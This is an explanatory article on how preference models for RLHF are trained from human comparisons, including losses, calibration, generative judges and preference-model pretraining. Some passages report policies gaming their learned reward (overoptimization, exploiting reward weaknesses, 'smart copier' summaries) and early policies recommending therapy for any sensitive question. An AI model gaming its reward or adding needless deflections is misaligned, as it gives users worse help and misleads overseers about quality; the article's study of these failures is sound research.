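# Preference models trained from human feedback: how they are built and how base model size affects their quality

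## What is a preference model, and why does alignment training use one?

A preference model is a language model that researchers have retrained to score responses. It takes a prompt and a candidate response and outputs a single number. If the retraining works, whichever of two responses to the same prompt people prefer tends to get the higher score. Many papers call it a reward model because it is mainly used to supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in turning a text predictor into an assistant. During RLHF, developers adjust another language model over hundreds of thousands of attempts or more so that its responses score well.

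Errors in the preference model therefore matter a lot. If it scores long answers higher than people would, training produces long answers. A natural remedy is to build the preference model from a larger language model, and researchers have been measuring since 2020 how much this helps.

### Language models, base models and policies

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by sampling one token after another from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 6.7B model has 6.7 billion parameters.

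Pretraining sets the model's parameters by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the model gets its grasp of language, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good responses that people wrote, and the model learns to reproduce the responses.

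Developers build a preference model from a pretrained language model, called its base model. They replace the last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The preference model keeps all the other layers, and with them whatever the base model learned in pretraining. This is the main reason to expect the base model's size to affect the preference model's quality.

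In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. A "policy" is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response, so the policy is the language model being trained.

### Why people compare responses, and why a model stands in for them

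Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the simplest reward would be a formula. Summarization researchers had used one for years, called ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE scores with the judgments of human labelers at OpenAI. In pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models, the summary that labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. In pairs from their best models, which were trained with human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

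Another option is to skip rewards and have people write ideal responses for the model to imitate. This is expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct response to write. Stiennon and colleagues add that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, because both depart from the human text.

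People could also rate each response on a numerical scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried this early on but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. Choosing the better of two responses is much easier than writing or grading one, and people can do it even when nobody could state the rule behind the choice.

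Training a policy requires more judgments than people have time to make. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response that needed a reward. They collected 5,000 human comparisons for their simpler tasks and 60,000 for summarization. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and their training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time. At that pace, two million human judgments would take at least tens of thousands of hours. A second run with one setting changed would need a new set of judgments, because the policy would produce different responses. A preference model can supply the rewards instead, because it generalizes from a limited set of human comparisons to new responses.

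### One pass through the RLHF loop

The summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues is a convenient example because the task is narrow and later work followed the same steps. They began with about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author, and fine-tuned a pretrained model to reproduce those summaries. This supervised model was the initial policy.

1. **Collect comparisons.** For each post the researchers drew summaries from several sources, among them the current policy, the initial policy and the author's own summary. A labeler saw two of them and chose the better. One comparison consists of the prompt (here the post), the two responses and the label.
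2. **Train the preference model.** The researchers took a copy of the supervised model, gave it a new output layer, and adjusted its parameters so that the chosen summary in each comparison would score above the rejected one.
3. **Train the policy on the scores.** The policy produced a summary, the preference model scored it as a whole, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring summaries more likely, while keeping each single update small. No person took part in this step.

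The new policy then supplies fresh responses for people to compare, and the loop can start again.

Between the second step and the third, developers usually check the preference model's accuracy. They hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the preferred response gets the higher score. A model that ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs as people did has an accuracy of 70%, and guessing gives 50%. These percentages look low compared with other machine learning benchmarks, partly because people disagree with each other. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7B preference model on summaries of news articles, which its training comparisons did not include, it matched the labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while two labelers matched each other 66.9% of the time.

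Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3B policy trained on human feedback to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained policies wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for these policies by about five percentage points, but the larger 6.7B policy still won about 65% of the time.

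### KL divergence and best-of-N

The third step has an obvious hazard. The preference model has seen only certain kinds of response, and a policy that chases its scores can drift towards text on which the scores mean little. Many recipes therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, with $\pi_0$ the initial policy and $\pi$ the current one, it is

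$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses $y$. Suppose that a prompt allows only two responses, "yes" and "no", and that the initial policy gives each a probability of 50%. If training leaves these alone, the divergence is 0. If training moves them to 90% and 10%, it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. A policy that always answers "yes" has reached 0.69, the most that this example permits.

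In training, the penalty enters through the reward for each response:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the preference model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the 90/10 case with $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the score of a "yes" by about 0.06 and raises the score of a "no", which the policy now gives less often, by about 0.16. The penalty therefore preserves some variety in the responses and keeps them close to those the preference model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues give both purposes.

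Opinions differ on whether the penalty is necessary. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set its strength at 0.001 and suspected it was unnecessary. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, removed it. Even when the KL divergence isn't part of the reward, it is useful for measuring how far training has moved a policy.

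Best-of-N uses the same preference model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With N = 4 and scores of 0.2, 1.1, −0.3 and 0.7, the user sees the response that scored 1.1. The method is easy to add to almost any model, but it requires generating N responses for each one shown. Like RLHF, it also depends on the preference model's accuracy. A larger N raises the chance of finding an excellent response, but also of finding one that the preference model overrates. Optimizing too hard for an imperfect score, by either method, is called overoptimization.

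### From video clips to chat assistants

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used on language models. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network fitted to these choices then supplied the reward. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but has no obvious reward formula. People judged less than 1% of the policy's behavior during training. The researchers also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, because otherwise the policy exploited weaknesses in the learned reward.

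Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained language models two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers chose the best of four responses. For continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a policy that people preferred to the original model 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. The policies became what the researchers describe as "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labelers preferred the results to reference summaries by human writers, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, and some labelers seem to have treated copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The preference model did predict the labelers'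 choices, but those choices differed from what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort in the 2020 summarization project into closing that gap. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of pairs, slightly more than the 73% on which researchers agreed with each other.

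Anthropic then broadened the goal from a single task to a general assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues used the term "preference model" for what the OpenAI papers called a "reward model", and trained such models from base models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They expected a policy's performance to improve roughly in proportion to the preference model's ability, since the policy can hardly be steered towards good behavior that the preference model fails to recognize. They had not yet tested this with reinforcement learning.

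Bai and colleagues ran the full loop the next year. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Some chose the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmfulness. In the last phase, the team retrained the preference models and policies about once a week, each time with comparisons of the newest policies' responses.

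### Where preference models remain in use

For some tasks, developers no longer need a preference model. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run code against tests, and give a reward only if the check succeeds. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has become the usual choice where it applies. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a checking program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned scorer is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. The guide adds that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so developers still use a learned scorer for it. Liu and colleagues likewise treat the two kinds of reward as complements, because a correctness check doesn't measure tone, style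 or safety.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA divided training this way. They trained a 72B preference model on 82,000 comparisons and used it for a first stage of RLHF aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and general quality. They then used checkable rewards in separate stages for exact instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. They kept math prompts out of the RLHF stage because including them in early experiments had lowered the score on a set of competition problems by 2%.

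The two kinds of reward can conflict. After the RLHF stage, an 8B model's score on a test of exact instruction-following dropped from 66.3 to 45.5. When the team used only a rule-based checker to repair this, people found the responses less appealing, because a badly written summary can meet a 300-word limit as well as a good one can. But RLHF raised the same model's score on a programming benchmark from 56.7 to 67.3 without using any programming prompts. The team attributes this gain to less rambling and repetition.

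Recipes from 2026 keep a similar split, but the form of the scorer is changing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a generative judge for tasks without a checkable answer. A generative judge is a preference model that writes its verdict as text instead of giving only a number. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) divides rewards the same way for a model that handles images. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the RLHF stage with a generative judge of 235 billion parameters, and its training data still includes human preference data. NVIDIA took a different approach in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), training several specialist models and then teaching Super, the larger of its two new models, to match each specialist on the relevant prompts. The specialist trained by RLHF handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of teaching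 and 30% in the second, which concentrated on chat quality and vision.

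## How is a preference model built from human comparisons?

### Collecting the comparisons

A preference model learns what people prefer only from the comparisons it is trained on, so what it learns depends heavily on who makes them and what those people are told. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers fairly little guidance and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to turn into rules.

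Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and early on about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The team decided whom to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. It did not check their choices between responses because it guessed that people who write well also judge well.

Each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers marked how strong each preference was. The team discarded comparisons with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally, so the training data has no ties or degrees of preference.

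The team collected helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the two often conflict. A preference model trained mainly on one does much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. In the harmlessness task, the response that workers picked as more harmful counted as the worse one in training. The responses came from three kinds of model:

| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
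| --- | --- | --- |
| A 52B model trained to imitate a helpful assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model with best-of-N, usually N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues came to regret always continuing the harmlessness conversations from the worse response, because this left the data with few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The preference model learned which responses to score low but very little about what a good one looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy in response to any remotely sensitive question, which the team attributed partly to the missing examples. They advise others to have workers pick the better response instead.

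The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reached with close supervision. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful, but nobody expected workers to check facts, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

More recent projects supervise labeling more tightly and leave much of it to language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators a written protocol. Annotators made the final decision, but they had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. Language models then labeled many more pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. After automatic filtering, the team had 26 million comparisons, and it trained on them with the same loss function that Anthropic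 had used in 2021.

### Replacing the last layer

Inside a language model, each token passes through a stack of layers and comes out as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer converts the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary (65,536 of them in the models of Askell and colleagues), and these become the next-token probabilities. The layer that replaces it in a preference model is much smaller. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

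$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the final token of the prompt $x$ followed by the response $y$, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are new parameters. If the hidden state has 8,192 numbers, this adds 8,193 parameters to the billions in the base model. Training adjusts all the parameters, including the base model's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same method for preference models with 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

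In these language models, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that position. The score therefore comes from the final token, the only one whose hidden state reflects the whole response. In a conversation, the preference model also takes all the earlier turns as input, but it scores only the last response.

Askell and colleagues put a special end-of-context token after every response and read the score there, and Bai and colleagues kept this method. Accuracy improved, and Askell and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a couple of extra words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "at first" follows "the company denied the report." Second, without a marker, the model can't tell whether the text has ended, so it has to produce a sensible score at every point where it might have. The choice of token hardly matters in principle, and they reused the one that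 normally marks the start of a text.

### From choices to a loss function

The labels record which of two responses people preferred, but the new layer must give each response its own number. A model of paired contests that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. It gives every competitor a positive strength $\theta$ and assumes that competitor $i$ beats competitor $j$ with probability $\theta_i / (\theta_i + \theta_j)$. For example, a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four.

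Scores can be negative and strengths can't, so let each strength be $e^r$, where $r$ is the score. The probability that people prefer the response labeled good is then

$$P(\text{good} \succ \text{bad}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{good}}}}{e^{r_{\text{good}}} + e^{r_{\text{bad}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})}} = \sigma(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r_{\text{good}}}$ gives the second form. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

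Training looks for parameters that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimize. Each comparison therefore contributes the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

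Askell and colleagues minimized the average of this loss over their comparisons. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to score differences.

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the human's actual choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, that probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The table also shows a tie and a case where the rejected response scores much higher.

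| Score of preferred response | Score of other response | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss | Size of the push on each score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |

The last column comes from the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each score changes. Writing $p$ for the predicted probability of the actual choice,

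$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{good}}} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{bad}}} = 1-p$$

Each training step pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking. So pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently have almost no effect, and confident mistakes have nearly the largest effect possible.

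That is the intended behavior, at least. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, noticed that it holds for the scores but not for the parameters that produce them. For the weights in the new layer, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,(h_{\text{good}} - h_{\text{bad}})$$

so the update also depends on how far apart the two hidden states are. Take two versions of a program that differ in a single wrong line. Their hidden states are nearly the same, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel, and the model learns little from the pair even if it has the order wrong. A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request have very different hidden states and cause a large update. The researchers grouped pairs with the same prediction error and found that updates still grew with the distance between hidden states. On RewardBench, a widely used set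 of test comparisons, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

One fix is to divide each pair's loss by the distance between its two responses, relative to a running average. In experiments on base models with 2B and 3B parameters, this raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category by over 5% in some settings. A larger base model might separate close pairs better to begin with, leaving less to fix, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

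### What a score means

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The added constant could even differ between prompts, because the two responses in a comparison always share a prompt. A score of 3 on a cooking question and 1 on a legal question therefore doesn't mean that the cooking answer is better, or even that it is good. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which only ranks responses to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues had to shift the scores of several preference models to a common average before comparing the models on one scale.

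A difference of 1 between two responses' scores predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Elo chess ratings work the same way on a different scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Bai and colleagues convert one point of preference model score into about 174 Elo points.

Scoring each response with a single number is a strong assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a more complicated process.

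### Why developers usually train for one pass

If 70% of people prefer one response to another and the data contains many of their votes, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But most datasets have only one label for each pair, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as the difference grows. The model can therefore always reduce its training loss slightly by becoming more certain. If it is trained on the same pair repeatedly, it can do this by memorizing the pair.

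For this reason, Bai and colleagues went through their data only once (one "epoch"), as they did in the earlier stage of training on public rankings. For human feedback, they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to one hundredth of the pretraining rate. Because the model trains on each comparison only once, its accuracy partway through training also shows roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved.

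Later developers mostly continued to use each comparison only once. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 72B parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers without reusing any. *Command A* (2025), which describes a model from the company Cohere, reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". Cohere instead trains in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons relabelled by several preference models, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

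Cohere also softens its labels, recording its most reliable comparisons as a 99.9% preference instead of a certainty, and reliable ties as 50%. The ideal score difference for a 99.9% label is about 6.9, whereas a label of certainty would make it infinite. For a tie it is zero, so the model can learn from the near-equal pairs that Bai and colleagues left out.

A second pass isn't always harmful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls one pass common practice but lists several recent projects that got strong results with two or more. Its team tried one, two and three passes when training 120 preference models. Askell and colleagues made four passes over some small sets of ethics questions because accuracy improved. The safe number of passes probably depends on the size of the dataset and how noisy its labels are, so developers do best to watch accuracy on held-out comparisons.

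### Checking the scores against people's choices

Accuracy measures only whether the better response gets the higher score. Score differences are also supposed to predict how often people will prefer one response, and developers can test those predictions. A preference model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, about 88% when they differ by 2, and so on.

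Bai and colleagues ran this test on comparisons that they had kept out of training, holding back 35% of the data instead of their usual 5% to get better statistics. They plotted accuracy against score difference, next to the curve that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Preference models trained only on helpfulness followed the curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores predicted. Askell and colleagues had earlier found good calibration on summaries at every model size except the smallest.

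Calibration matters for RLHF because the score itself serves as the reward. If scores are calibrated, a policy whose responses score one point higher than another's should win about 73% of their comparisons. Bai and colleagues admit that there is no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, except that earlier work did. They suggest that penalizing bad responses more heavily might work better.

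The preference models were less well calibrated at high scores. Bai and colleagues attributed this to having few comparisons between two very good responses. Their final preference model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original assistant, 70% on those from best-of-N and 67% on those from RLHF policies. A model can be less accurate and still well calibrated, because two excellent responses should have similar scores, and a model that predicts 55% and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But crowdworkers' preferences between successive versions of a policy also differed from what the scores predicted. This was one reason Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons each week.

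On a small test set written by people, the preference model ranked 86% of pairs correctly but was confidently wrong about three, all involving honesty. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other response is fluent and detailed but gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The preference model strongly favored the wrong answer. Its training data contained only responses written by language models, which Bai and colleagues think may explain the mistake. Good calibration on familiar kinds of response is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

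Few developers report calibration, perhaps because they expect it to follow from accuracy. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between the two for preference models on a popular benchmark. A developer who chooses between two preference models by accuracy alone could therefore pick the one whose score differences are less reliable.

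### Generative judges

The second way to build a preference model keeps the word-prediction layer. The resulting model, called a generative judge, reads the prompt and usually two responses, then writes which is better. For example, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) built two versions of a simple judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their prompt explains that two AI models received the same instruction, shows the instruction and the replies labeled A and B, and asks for one letter in a fixed format. One version writes the letter immediately, and the other writes out its reasoning first.

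The version without reasoning needs only supervised fine-tuning. Each training example is a filled-in prompt with the correct letter, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that letter. This is very close to the Bradley–Terry loss, because a language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and then converts the scores to probabilities. If only A and B are plausible, the probability of A is the logistic function of the difference between their scores.

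The main change is that each number now depends on both responses, so the judge can compare them directly, which a scorer that reads them separately can't do. But its verdicts may not form a consistent ranking, and it may pick a different response when the two swap places. Raychev and colleagues therefore trained on every pair in both orders. When they used the judge to train a policy, they ran it on each pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts canceled out.

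Supervised fine-tuning is harder to apply to a judge that reasons, because comparison data records people's choices but not their reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding only the verdict. Raychev and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them. Their judge generated eight pieces of reasoning for each pair, and each earned 1 if it ended in the right verdict and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight are right, the six correct attempts get a value of about +0.58 and the two wrong ones about −1.73. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every value is 0 and the pair provides no training signal.

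Training a 4B model with GRPO raised the share of its reasoning that led to the right verdict from 60.0% to 83.2%, far more than the alternatives did. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful reasoning (STaR) raised the figure to 60.7%, and fine-tuning it on reasoning from a 32B model raised it to 64.7%. The "right" verdicts came from another 32B judge, trained on Reddit votes for short stories, so these figures measure agreement with that judge and not directly with people. The team also doubled the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was mostly right in both orders, but this had no effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling.

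*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that NVIDIA built for production use. The company started from an open model with 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, and trained it with GRPO on human preference data plus some synthetic safety examples. The judge reads the conversation, the latest request and two responses. It discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and finally a ranking from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The reward for each attempt is

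$$R = -10\,F - |P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, each $P$ is a number that the judge wrote, and each $G$ is the corresponding number in the data. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the helpfulness scores and $r$ for the ranking. If the data says 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, and the judge writes 4, 3 and a ranking of 3, it is off by one twice and earns −2. A perfect answer earns 0. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss on plain choices, this reward uses how good each response was and how large the gap was. NVIDIA also trained on every pair in both orders.

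The scores must then be converted into a reward for each response. During RLHF, the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and judging every pair would take 120 comparisons. NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Each response appears once in the first position and once in the second, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores, adjusted for length. If both responses in a comparison get the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, two scores of 4 with a ranking of 2 become 5.5 and 2.5. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a judge trained the same way but compares all pairs to get a better training signal.

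Some preference models fall between those that output a score and those that write a verdict. The generative models in *RLBFF* (2025), also from NVIDIA, answer "Yes" or "No", and the reward comes from the probabilities of those two words. The team trained these models for three epochs but its Bradley–Terry models for only one, citing earlier findings that Bradley–Terry models overfit after the first epoch.

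NVIDIA says it used a judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* because several studies had found that judges generalize better than Bradley–Terry models. But a reasoning judge takes more computation, because it has to write an argument for every pair, while a scorer reads each response once and outputs a number. The training setup in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) allows up to 12,000 tokens for each argument.

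## What can a preference model learn before it sees human feedback?

Human comparisons are expensive, so a preference model often has only thousands or tens of thousands of them to learn from. The web holds millions of judgments that people made for other reasons, such as votes on forum answers. In 2021 Askell and colleagues proposed learning from these first, in a stage they called preference model pretraining. Their full sequence is:

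1. **Language model pretraining.** This produces the base model.
2. **Preference model pretraining.** The model learns to score text from millions of public pairs.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on a small set of comparisons for the task that matters.

They hoped that a model with a general sense of what makes one text better than another would need fewer human labels in the third stage.

### Rankings from public websites

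The pairs for the second stage came from three places.

| Source | Better text | Worse text | Training pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | Answer with the higher score | Another answer to the same question | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | Comment with more upvotes | Another comment at the same point in the discussion | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | Section after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | The vandalized version | 1.4 million |

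The team scored each Stack Exchange answer as the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. Two answers could form a pair only if their scores differed, which kept near-ties out of the data. For example, an answer with 30 upvotes scores 5, so it could be paired with one that has 2 upvotes and scores 2, but not with one that has 31 upvotes and also scores 5. For Reddit, the team used only forums it considered good. It left out a forum where users judge each other's conduct, because that forum overlapped with an ethics test the team planned to use. The WorldPM project later used forum data on a larger scale.

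### Turning one ranked pair into two good/bad pairs

Askell and colleagues got better results when they didn't train on the rankings directly. Suppose someone asks how to undo their last commit in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Answer A gives the right command and has 30 upvotes. Answer B recommends deleting the folder and starting again, and has 2. The conversion puts a label in front of each answer and produces two new pairs:

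| | Should score higher | Should score lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ranked pair | A | B |
| First good/bad pair | GOOD: A | BAD: A |
| Second good/bad pair | BAD: B | GOOD: B |

The original pair trains the model to score A above B. Each new pair contains the same answer twice, with opposite labels, so the model learns whether a label fits an answer without having to rank A against B.

After fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, models pretrained on good/bad pairs were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models pretrained on ranked pairs. With 5,000 comparisons, the advantage was about 2 points. This surprised some of the team, since the purpose of a preference model is to rank. Their explanation is that ranked pretraining teaches a detailed ordering, which fine-tuning must undo if the next task needs a different one, and that good/bad pretraining leaves less to undo.

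They tested this on artificial data. They put 676 symbols (every ordered pair of capital letters) in a random order, then made four scrambled copies by swapping 10, 40, 160 or 640 random pairs of symbols. They pretrained one model on each scrambled order and another on good/bad labels, where the first half of the true order counted as good. Then they fine-tuned all of them on the true order. The more scrambled the pretraining order, the more fine-tuning examples a model needed, and with enough scrambling, pretraining was worse than none. The good/bad model did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order. So pretraining on a mismatched ranking can hurt fine-tuning, as the explanation requires. The experiment can't show that forum votes are mismatched to summaries or ethics questions, though the 5-point gap makes it plausible.

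The team also trained the model to predict the text of the better response, token by token, alongside the preference loss. With the preference loss alone, pretraining helped when there were very few fine-tuning examples, but with more examples the model did worse than it would have without pretraining. The researchers suspect that the model had learned shallow cues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that predicting text forced it to keep using richer features.

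### Larger models gained more

Askell and colleagues measured the benefit of this extra stage on seven tasks: comparisons of summaries, the HellaSwag commonsense test, and five sets of ethics questions. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, the stage clearly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less.

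The shrinking gain is consistent with public rankings partly substituting for human labels. The pretraining data had little in common with the tests, so to benefit, a model has to carry over something general from vandalized encyclopedia pages to summaries of Reddit posts. The benefit may depend on size because larger base models represent qualities like relevance and accuracy well enough to do this, while smaller ones learn patterns specific to each website. The results for the largest model, with 52B parameters, fit this explanation, since it transferred significantly better than the smaller models even though its loss on the public rankings was worse than their trend predicted. Preference model pretraining therefore increases the advantage of a large base model and does little to make up for a small one.

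In a smaller experiment, the team kept the better comment in each Reddit pair and replaced the worse one with text from a language model. Pretraining on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summaries, with mixed results on ethics. The likely reason is that HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries are also machine-written. Still, the experiment suggests a source of data that is easier to collect, since these pairs need no votes and any well-written human text could serve as the better half.

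### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, which pretrains a model to recognize whether two responses came from the same policy, without using judgments of quality.

The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF. If training maximizes the score $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

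$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

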